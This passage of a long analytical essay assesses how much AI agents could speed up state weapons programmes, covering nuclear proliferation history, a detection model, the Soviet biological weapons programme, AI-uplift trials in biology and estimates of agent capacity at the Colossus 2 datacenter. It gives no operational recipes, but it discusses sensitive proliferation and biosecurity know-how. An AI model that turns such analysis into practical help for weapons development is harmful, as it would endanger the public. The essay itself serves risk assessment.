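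Iraq is only a partial example of a country with a design but no material. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Iraq was notably successful at buying equipment but then needed time to learn how to operate it. When it was defeated in 1991, it still had unsolved problems with both the material and the weapon design. Better theorists might therefore have helped, but Iraq had not made enough material for one bomb, so it could not have built one even with a perfect design.

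Libya tried to solve this problem by buying the technology. Its supplier was A.Q. Khan, who had taken plans for uranium centrifuges from a European company to Pakistan and later built an international network to sell the technology. He apparently promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist, uses Khan's network as a test case because it should have spread technology easily. He quotes Khan, who blamed the network's failure in Libya and its struggles in Iran on the lack of "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

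Montgomery thinks Khan's help may have slowed his customers down. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the original designers' choices. By one estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan took six years to get a working centrifuge from them, while countries that developed their own simpler centrifuges took two years on average. Foreign intelligence agencies could also track the shared parts, and in 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be intercepted.

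A datacenter might have helped with some of this, because planning, supervision and checking drawings are cognitive labour. A team of AI agents could have found errors in Khan's plans or told Saddam which of his managers were exaggerating. But Saddam and Gaddafi had deliberately weakened their institutions, and a ruler who fears competent officials may not want an AI that makes them more effective. Good advice also would not have given Libya the technicians it lacked. Pakistan, which did build a bomb, had far more help. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. If the reports are right, Pakistan had both a design and material, but Dennis thinks these barely sped up its programme because the Pakistanis still had to learn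 how to build a bomb.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Dennis calls what the Pakistanis still had to learn tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and example and that written instructions do not fully convey. The classic account of its role in weapons work is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skill would die with them, even if the textbooks survived. A later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention, and in that sense the world could "uninvent" the bomb.

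Their main evidence is how long it took other countries to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full backing and took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also tried to copy the bomb, but took longer still and ended up with a different design.

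The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four-year delay may have come mostly from having to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. Livermore is a better case. It had access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos and to American fissile material, but its first two bomb tests failed, and one of them left the test tower standing. Dennis mentions another possible explanation for these failures, which is that the new laboratory was not copying existing weapons because it wanted its own to be completely different from those of Los Alamos.

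The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, since three beginners produced a credible design without advice from an experienced designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. So tacit knowledge probably matters less for a simple bomb design than for advanced weapons and for running the plants.

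The evidence is stronger for advanced weapons. Dennis reports that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty people at that level. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement. Designers also needed evidence before they trusted the simulations. By Dennis's account, 10 to 30 percent of American nuclear tests were done to check the software's predictions rather than to try out a particular weapon. Designers were often happy if the result came within 25 percent of the prediction.

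The lack of test results is a serious difficulty for the research claim. A datacenter's advantage depends on an easy check, and for an advanced weapon the obvious one is simulation. A country that has never tested a weapon cannot tell whether its simulation software is right, so it could run a million designs and still not know which would work.

### Whether AI could learn the skill

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If people could write a skill down but haven't, an AI could help them do it by watching technicians at work, questioning them about their choices and recording every failure.

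There are two other reasons to expect AI to erode this barrier. First, some skills are eventually built into machines. Early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, and today laboratories buy a machine. Second, an AI that had somehow acquired a designer's judgement would not retire or need to train a replacement.

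Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that a government that wanted AI for a weapons programme would find people who knew how to work with it, because businesses everywhere already use it. They compare this to Ukraine, whose hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone force. They are responding to Montgomery, who thinks countries struggle to absorb new technology and bases this on centrifuges and other specialised hardware, which Allison and Herzog consider different from AI.

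That answer is fair for adopting AI, but it doesn't help much with uranium. Ukraine's drone racers already knew how to fly drones, whereas an office worker who is good with chatbots has learned nothing about running an enrichment plant. An AI would also need to know how such plants run, and much of that knowledge is secret and some was never written down. It could learn by trial and error, as the Soviet engineers did, but each trial would need equipment and, at some point, nuclear material.

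Bajema and Zarka take a similar view. They think AI can turn some expert knowledge into written guidance and suggest what to do when something goes wrong, but cannot supply the physical skill that delicate work requires. It may also create a need for new skills as teams learn to work with it. They say this could change if AI came to control capable robots, or if it matched human knowledge in every field and began to advance science by itself. The second development looks much closer now than when they wrote in September 2025, but robots would matter more for a uranium plant.

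Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. Even if AI removed this delay, a programme would still have to build the plants.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog have gone furthest in putting numbers on the question. Their model, published in *Risk Analysis*, represents a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others find out. AI, 3D printing and simulation software belong to the first group, and satellites, sensors and inspectors' tools to the second. They present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

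They give each side a score. The detectors start at 50 and rise in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven, because governments tend to improve monitoring only after a crisis. The proliferators start at 20, and their score P grows smoothly. After t years it is

P = 120/(1 + 5e^(−gt))

where g is the growth rate and 120 is a ceiling that stands for the limits set by materials and physics. What matters is the gap, G, which is the proliferators' score minus the detectors'. The chance that a secret programme is found is

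0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4G))

The paper prints this formula with a sign reversed in two places, but its results match the version here. The detectors find 98 percent of secret programmes when they are ten points ahead and 12 percent when they are ten points behind. The figure never falls below 10 percent, because a leak or a lucky find is always possible.

The last input is how often countries try, which Allison and Herzog assume is 0.05 times a year worldwide, or once every twenty years. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and summing over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

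They run the model for three futures. In Limited AI, the technologies that help proliferators double every three years, and models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, which AI has already passed. In Disruptive AI, the doubling time is 25 months, roughly the pace of improvement in computer chips and from GPT-4 to OpenAI's later o3 model. In Transformative AI, it is seven months, as it was for some AI capabilities when they wrote.

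Each future also has three variations. One adds a detection "moonshot", a crash programme that raises the detectors' score to 82 within six years and makes their tools more precise. Another adds opportunism, where attempts become up to four times as frequent once proliferators are far ahead. The third adds both.

| Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
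|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| With detection moonshot | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| With opportunism | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| With both | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

In the basic model, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in a decade rises from 16 percent with Limited AI to 33 percent with Transformative AI. With opportunism it reaches 76 percent. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well against slow or moderate progress but not against the fastest progress. If progress were that fast, they would put more effort into controlling the technology and giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

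A short calculation reproduces the basic results. With Limited AI, the proliferators overtake the detectors after about 6.3 years. Almost none escape detection before then, but about 90 percent do afterwards. Multiplying the remaining 3.7 years by 0.05 attempts a year and by 0.9 gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts. With Transformative AI, the proliferators overtake the detectors after 1.1 years, and the same calculation gives 0.40. The moonshot fails in that scenario because it delays that point by only about four months.

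The results therefore depend heavily on when one invented score passes another. Some of the inputs are based on measurements, but most are not.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 3 years, 25 months, 7 months | Real trends in AI, chips and other technologies, applied by analogy to bomb-making |
| Attempts per year | 0.05 | Partly measured: two new secret programmes discovered in 34 years gives 0.06 |
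| Steepness of the detection formula | 0.4 | Chosen to fit the 90 percent detection target of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Starting scores | 20 and 50 | Judgement, reflecting a consensus that detectors are ahead |
| Detector improvements | +5 and +4 | Judgement, by analogy with past upgrades |
| Minimum chance of detection | 10% | Judgement |
| Ceiling for proliferators | 120 | Judgement |
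| Effect of opportunism | Up to 4 times | Judgement |

Even the partly measured inputs have problems. The count of past attempts includes only discovered ones. The detection formula is supposed to match the IAEA's 90 percent target, but does so only when detectors are about five points ahead. At the model's starting gap of 30 points, a secret programme has less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping detection. That is hard to believe, because the inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

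Allison and Herzog also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own equations it would cut the risk by about 6 percent.

### Whether the model supports a material limit

Allison and Herzog conclude that AI compresses design work quickly, while "material throughput and physics impose hard stops". Both claims were assumptions in the model, so its results can't confirm either.

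The hard stop also has very little effect in the model, because Allison and Herzog set it at 120, about twice the detectors' final score. Once proliferators are ten or fifteen points ahead, almost all of those who could escape detection already do, and in the basic model a higher score does not help them. The fastest scenario gives about 0.4 undetected attempts with a ceiling anywhere between 80 and 200. With a ceiling of 50, equal to the detectors' score today, it gives about 0.03, or about 0.09 if proliferators reach that ceiling at once. Allison and Herzog tested only ceilings between 100 and 140.

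Scoring proliferators with a single number is part of the problem, because excellent design software can then make up for a lack of uranium. The speed-up formula used for the Manhattan Project is closer to what happened in Iraq, since faster thinking in that formula does not shorten the physical steps.

The model also counts any undetected attempt as a success for the proliferators, whether or not it produces a bomb. Iraq's programme before 1991 would have counted, although it never made enough material for a weapon. Allison and Herzog list four secret programmes discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Only North Korea's is known to have produced a bomb.

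The historical evidence supports their conclusion better than the model does. The Nth Country Experiment shows that designing a weapon was already a small job by 1967, while the wartime accounts and the Iraqi and Libyan failures show that producing the material was still a large one. The two authors argue that this might change because AI could help countries plan and run the production of fissile material and, together with 3D printing, could let them make parts that export controls now keep from them. Plants might then become smaller and harder to detect. If so, a high ceiling would be justified, and AI would weaken the barrier that stopped Iraq and Libya. Bajema and Zarka considered much the same technologies and expected only gains in efficiency. Neither study measured how much time or equipment AI has saved at a working enrichment plant, which is the evidence needed to choose between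 them.

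## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons don't need a uranium plant, so they seem to be where AI's thinking is most likely to replace industry. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which involved tens of thousands of people and lasted more than sixty years. It expanded the programme in the early 1970s to exploit genetic engineering, then a new science, but the stockpile still contained no engineered strains in 1990. Whether AI in a datacenter would have changed that depends on what held the scientists back.

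### Scale and results

The programme began in 1928, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, which University of Maryland historian Leitenberg (2014) submitted to the US Congress. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. A few months later the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It secretly violated the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975.

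The ministries of defence, agriculture and health each ran part of the programme, as did Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a large military test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants stood in reserve to start mass production if war with the United States looked likely.

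Published estimates of the workforce are both above and below the 50,000 that Shulman gave Patel. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives 25,000 to 32,000 at the peak. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's standard history, gives 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. The estimates probably count different institutions.

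All of these staff estimates overstate the number of people designing weapons. FAS reports that Biopreparat's staff divided their time about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. If the same was true elsewhere in the programme, Shulman's 50,000 would fall to 25,000, and many of those would have been technicians, guards and plant workers.

Shulman's remark that the programme did not develop very much is only partly right. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents as weapons. The introduction to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion among scholars, cites a newspaper report, based on a defector's account, of hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The programme's output also endangered Soviet citizens, and in 1979 an accident at a plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for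 germ warfare*, 2012).

The new science produced much less. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme, which the Nixon administration shut down in 1969. The Soviet military also could not reach the continental United States with these weapons, apart from Alaska. Some achievements may still be secret, because three Ministry of Defence laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

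### Weak science or a bad system

Shulman blames the biology of the time, and the dates fit this explanation. Eden notes that the standard method of copying DNA arrived in the early to mid-1980s, synthetic biology around 2000 and precise gene editing in 2012. Soviet scientists therefore did most of their genetic work before the best tools existed. If that was the main obstacle, AI might have helped by inventing the tools sooner. That would help a new programme less, since laboratories can now buy them.

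Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, thinks the main obstacles lay in how people worked together. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) draws on the American and Soviet programmes to argue that having the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so success depends on specialised skill. Her 2014 book of the same main title, which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists in both countries, adds that researchers constantly adjust their written procedures and rarely record the changes, so another laboratory usually needs a visit from somebody who has done the work.

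The Soviet system made such visits difficult. According to an account published by the Arms Control Association, officials stopped knowledge from passing between institutes, and even within them, mainly to keep the programme secret. When a problem demanded rare expertise, they let a small group of scientists visit to help. Some scientists carried out orders they knew were unrealistic. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that central planning, shortages and political interference led staff to concentrate on following procedure, and sometimes to fake results. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough.

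It is difficult to tell whether old biology or poor organisation did more to hold back the Soviet programme, because the American programme, the obvious comparison, had both problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the American programme as badly coordinated, often reorganised and a low priority for the government. Her interviews are the best available evidence about daily work, although former scientists may prefer to blame their superiors. Comparing Soviet institutes with one another would be a better test. One former director told interviewers that he had protected his staff from political interference and encouraged them to solve problems together. If institutes like his did much better with the same science, her argument that poor organisation was to blame would be far stronger.

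The lack of tools probably slowed genetic engineering, while secrecy and bad management probably explain why so many people added so little to one another's work.

AI might have made secrecy less of a hindrance. A system with access to every institute's notebooks could have passed a solution from one institute to another without letting the scientists meet. But it could not have read the adjustments that nobody wrote down, and the faked results would have misled it. Scientists also obeyed orders they knew to be unrealistic, and a shortage of advice was not the reason. Leitenberg reports that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo about the programme, and they could have given an AI system false information too.

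### What AI adds at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help with hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants attempted five tasks that used harmless materials to simulate parts of producing a virus.

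Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists taken before the results came out. Most forecasters expected AI to provide a clear benefit, and the average predicted completion rate was 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

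The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore suggests that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but that a smaller, useful one is possible.

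Without a teacher, 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the AI group managed to keep cells alive. This weakens the case that manual skill is the main barrier, because the task involves sterile technique and judging by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements.

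Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness were mistakes in planning. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate for the hands-on part at 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

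The 41 percent may be too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the reanalysis suggests that more of the difficulty was cognitive than the headline result implied. Repeating the trial with current models might well show a larger benefit.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and dispute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's use of the concept of tacit knowledge. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also worked on the reanalysis. They argue that the real barrier is expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks alone, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory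 skill is common.

This distinction helps the research claim, because an AI might supply judgement. But it doesn't fully answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The Soviet Union had plenty of trained biologists, and she mainly explains why they achieved so little together.

### What AI adds on paper

AI helps much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of questions and computer exercises, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI had results on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

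Tests of judgement support the same conclusion. In a January 2026 interview with Wiblin, Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, discussed a set of questions on why virology experiments go wrong. The best models of early 2025 scored about 45 percent, while virologists scored 22 percent in their own specialities. Moulange takes this as evidence that the tacit knowledge barrier is crumbling, though he accepts that such a test cannot measure physical skills. The questions also include an accurate description of what happened, which a real laboratory may lack.

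Writing a complete plan is harder than answering questions. Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 over five attempts. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be difficult for experts to carry out.

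A plan with four fatal errors will fail if followed as written, as will one with six. But a well-equipped laboratory would find the errors by testing each step, so having fewer of them would save it months of work. The trial is therefore better evidence of how AI might speed up a competent team than of whether it could make an amateur succeed.

Developers still rely heavily on written exercises. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial with novices that did not test any of the plans in a laboratory and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection says bench trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

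### Whether training increases the benefit

Moulange thinks that people with some training gain more from AI than novices do. Moulange assumes that as expertise increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. On that assumption, a complete beginner fails even with good advice, a leading expert hardly needs it, and the same amount of help makes the most difference to people in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, gives the more practical reason that users with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

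Anthropic's exercises partly support this. In a defensive exercise described in its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, five teams with AI had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had biologists from other fields. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. However, the exercise could not measure how much AI helped, because every team had it. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

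There is little direct evidence on how AI's benefit to trained biologists compares with its benefit to novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience in biology changed how much AI helped participants keep cells alive, but nearly all their participants were beginners. Zhang and colleagues showed that AI can help novices a great deal on written questions. There seems to be no published trial of trained biologists working at the bench with and without AI, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for researchers to design such studies. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether controlled trials overstate or understate AI's effect in real laboratories.

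People with scientific training are interested in help from AI. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. The cases do not show how much Claude contributed.

### What a state's datacenter could replace

AI in a datacenter could do much of the reading, planning and analysis that Soviet scientists did, suggest why an experiment had failed, and share lessons between institutes that were not allowed to communicate. People would still have to run the experiments and handle living material safely, at least until machines can do more of that work. The programme would also need secure laboratories and a place to test the results, and an arsenal on the Soviet scale would need factories.

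The need for testing limits the value of extra thinking. Biological designs usually have to be tested in a laboratory, because a computer cannot yet confirm how a new organism will behave. A laboratory that could test a hundred designs a month would need more than eight years to test ten thousand, even if a datacenter produced them all in an afternoon. AI would save most of that time only if it could identify the few designs worth testing.

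Current models are uneven at this. On average, Mythos Preview outperformed three-quarters of 57 human specialists at predicting how genetic sequences would function from a small set of measurements. But that task had a clear score, and the measurements already existed. Anthropic concluded that, on open-ended plans, the model could not separate workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that it rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. Such a model might have sped up the work of Soviet researchers, who spent twenty years following American lines of work, without giving them many new directions.

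Trials with novices are weak evidence of what a government could do, because a government can hire graduates, build laboratories and repeat a failed experiment for years. A small group has few of these advantages, but it does not need an arsenal or a chain of command, and it might settle for a weapon that no army would accept. Shulman's scenario, in which one contagious pathogen serves as a deterrent, falls between the government and small-group cases. It would not require reserve plants like the Soviet ones, but the threat would have to be credible to deter a superpower, which would probably require testing.

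For a government, it matters more whether AI can replace the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could not, because its ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it made errors that only experts would catch. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, but notes that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no outside check of it. Some governments already employ such specialists and would gain less from a model that matched them, but others might be able to start a programme they could not otherwise staff.

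Wiblin suggests that for the hardest biological projects, only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to make the difference. If so, AI would most help organisations that no one has studied in a trial. The share of their work that is thinking (f in the earlier formula) is probably higher than in a nuclear programme, since there is no fissile material to make. The evidence does not support a numerical estimate, because Soviet records are incomplete and the modern trials measure individuals over hours or weeks, whereas a weapons programme would depend on teams working for years.

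## Colossus 2 and the number of AI researchers one datacenter could run

Colossus 2, the most powerful AI datacenter in the world, could probably run between half a million and 14 million AI agents at once. Current prices suggest that the figure is towards the lower end, but even half a million is about 250 times the staff of wartime Los Alamos. How much research the agents could do depends mainly on the quality of their work, which is much harder to measure than electricity or chips.

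### The site and its power

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, and shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Using satellite images, drone footage and company filings, the research group Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 946 megawatts in August and September 2026, according to its profile *Colossus 2*. On 27 November, it raised that estimate to 1,246 megawatts and its cost estimate from $35.8 billion to $47.2 billion, according to *AI data centers updates*. Such revisions are normal, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

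The number of agents running at once, N, is

N = P × u / p

where P is the IT power, u is the share of it that the project uses, and p is the power each running agent needs. With the older figure for P, every result below would be about a quarter lower.

Large AI datacenters typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so even a project using the whole site would not use all of P. A tenant renting a third of a site that runs at 60 percent would have a u of 0.2. A government that took over the whole site and ran it well might reach 0.8.

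### How many agents can share a chip

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate each token, the chips have to read the whole model from memory. Hundreds of agents can share each reading, so each agent needs much less chip time. But the chips also have to read each agent's working memory separately, which covers everything the agent has read and written so far.

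Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the memory needed to run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The model takes up 500 gigabytes. An agent's working memory takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte after 8,500 tokens, and would take up about 4 gigabytes after 128,000. At that length, the working memories of 125 agents take up as much space as the model, so sharing the model saves much less than at 8,500 tokens.

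Epoch adjusted its calculation to fit 111 test runs on real hardware, then estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Nvidia chips of the types used in Colossus 2 could generate. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second if the agents read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, 6 billion if they read 25,000, and 500 million if they read 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per agent, each chip could run about 170, 50 or 4 agents, respectively.

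Two hardware tests gave results near the middle figure. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports a score of 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 system with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed their own company's coding sessions, which had much longer histories. They describe one run with 384 simultaneous sessions on eight chips, or 48 per chip.

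NVIDIA also gives a figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would mean 76 million agents at Colossus 2. However, the Artificial Analysis benchmark counts only the power that the chips and their attached memory draw. Colossus 2 has about 585,000 chips and 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip, more than twice what the benchmark counts. At 57.5 agents per chip, the site could run about 34 million agents.

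These tests probably overstate how many copies of the strongest models one datacenter could run, because those models are larger. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it is nearly three times the size of K2.6. Epoch's lowest estimate may be too low, though. It seems to assume that the model reprocesses an agent's whole history at every request, whereas the systems that Quilici and colleagues tested could reuse more than 95 percent of it.

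| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 4 | 50 | 170 |
| Power per agent (p) | 500 W | 43 W | 13 W |
| Share of the site (u) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Agents at once (N) | 500,000 | 14 million | 77 million |

### From agents to researchers

An agent is not the same as a researcher. The number of researcher-equivalents, R, is

R = N × h × v × q

where h is the hours an agent works compared with a person, v is its speed, and q is the quality of its work. A q of 1 means that an agent gets as much useful research out of a given amount of work as a competent scientist does.

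An agent can work all 168 hours of the week and a person works about 40, so h is 4.2. Speed, v, is less certain. Thirty-five tokens a second is roughly ten times as fast as people talk, but agents write out reasoning that people do in their heads, and they have to wait for programs to run. Reasonable guesses for v are 1, 3 and 10. Amodei's upper figure of 100 times human speed would mean far fewer agents, since each chip can serve many slow agents or a few fast ones.

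| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once (N) | 500,000 | 14 million | 77 million |
| Hours (h) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Speed (v) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Researcher-equivalents if q = 1 | 2.1 million | 180 million | 3.2 billion |
| q needed to equal 2,000 researchers | 1/1,000 | 1/90,000 | 1/1,600,000 |

The last row uses 2,000 as the size of wartime Los Alamos, although many of its staff were not scientists. Even in the low case, Colossus 2 could match the output of 2,000 researchers if each agent were only a thousandth as productive as a human researcher. The large uncertainty about chips and electricity therefore hardly affects the comparison.

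But quality doesn't really work as a multiplier, because q needs a separate value for each kind of problem and may be zero for some. A thousand agents, each with a thousandth of a scientist's output, might replace the scientist if the work splits into small, easily checked pieces, but not if it depends on an insight that none of them can reach.

The evidence on q is mixed. About 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, so q was well above 1 for that piece of mathematics. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

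Agents that need supervision also create work for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. If each of 14 million agents did three such tasks a day, half the tasks needed one intervention, and a supervisor could handle one intervention every five minutes, the project would need about 220,000 supervisors, more than the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. Better models would need less help, but until they need almost none, the number of competent people available would limit the number of useful agents well before electricity did.

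Amodei's figure of 50 million geniuses is more than three times the middle estimate and about two-thirds of the high one. One site could come close to that number within a few years, and might already exceed it with a smaller model on short tasks. It is more doubtful whether those agents would be geniuses, since his definition implies a q above 1 in most fields.

### What prices suggest

Prices provide a separate check on the number of agents. The $47.2 billion cost of Colossus 2 comes to $32 million a day when spread over four years, the period over which Berg and Ho write off AI chips. Electricity might raise the daily cost to $35 million. An agent would then cost about $1.20 a day if each chip ran 50 agents, or about $15 if it ran four.

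Customers pay much more. Epoch AI calculates that, after counting the cost of the text the model reads, $300 buys about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An agent writing 35 tokens a second nonstop produces about 3 million a day, which would cost $180 from Claude or $36 from Kimi.

Because anyone can run Kimi, competition should keep its price fairly close to cost. A price of $36 is plausible if the cost is $15, but would be a thirtyfold mark-up if the cost were $1.20. Idle chips and older hardware may explain some of that mark-up. Even so, commercial services probably run far fewer agents per chip than the hardware tests do. This is the main reason to favour the lower part of the range.

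According to a second OpenAI report, from November, the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. At Claude's price, that would keep about 13 agents running round the clock. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day, or nearly 130 agents.

If Colossus 2 sold its output at cost, $35 million a day would supply about 15,000 researchers at the median OpenAI rate. If list prices are three times the cost, it could supply about 45,000. This is much more modest than running millions of independent AI scientists, but researchers already use AI this way. A weapons programme with a few thousand scientists could give each of them a team of agents using only a small part of the site.

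OpenAI's use of agents also suggests, indirectly, that their work is worth less than human work. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If a day of each had been worth the same, the organisation would in effect have quadrupled in size. OpenAI does not report anything like that, and it expects overall progress to rise by less than its measures of agent activity. It also still employs its researchers, which would make little sense if $180 a day bought equally good work.

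That could change quickly. The median was only $600 a day in August, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. This growth shows that researchers are finding more uses for agents, though some of the extra use may be on work they would not have paid a person to do.

### The smallest cluster that could run a few thousand agents

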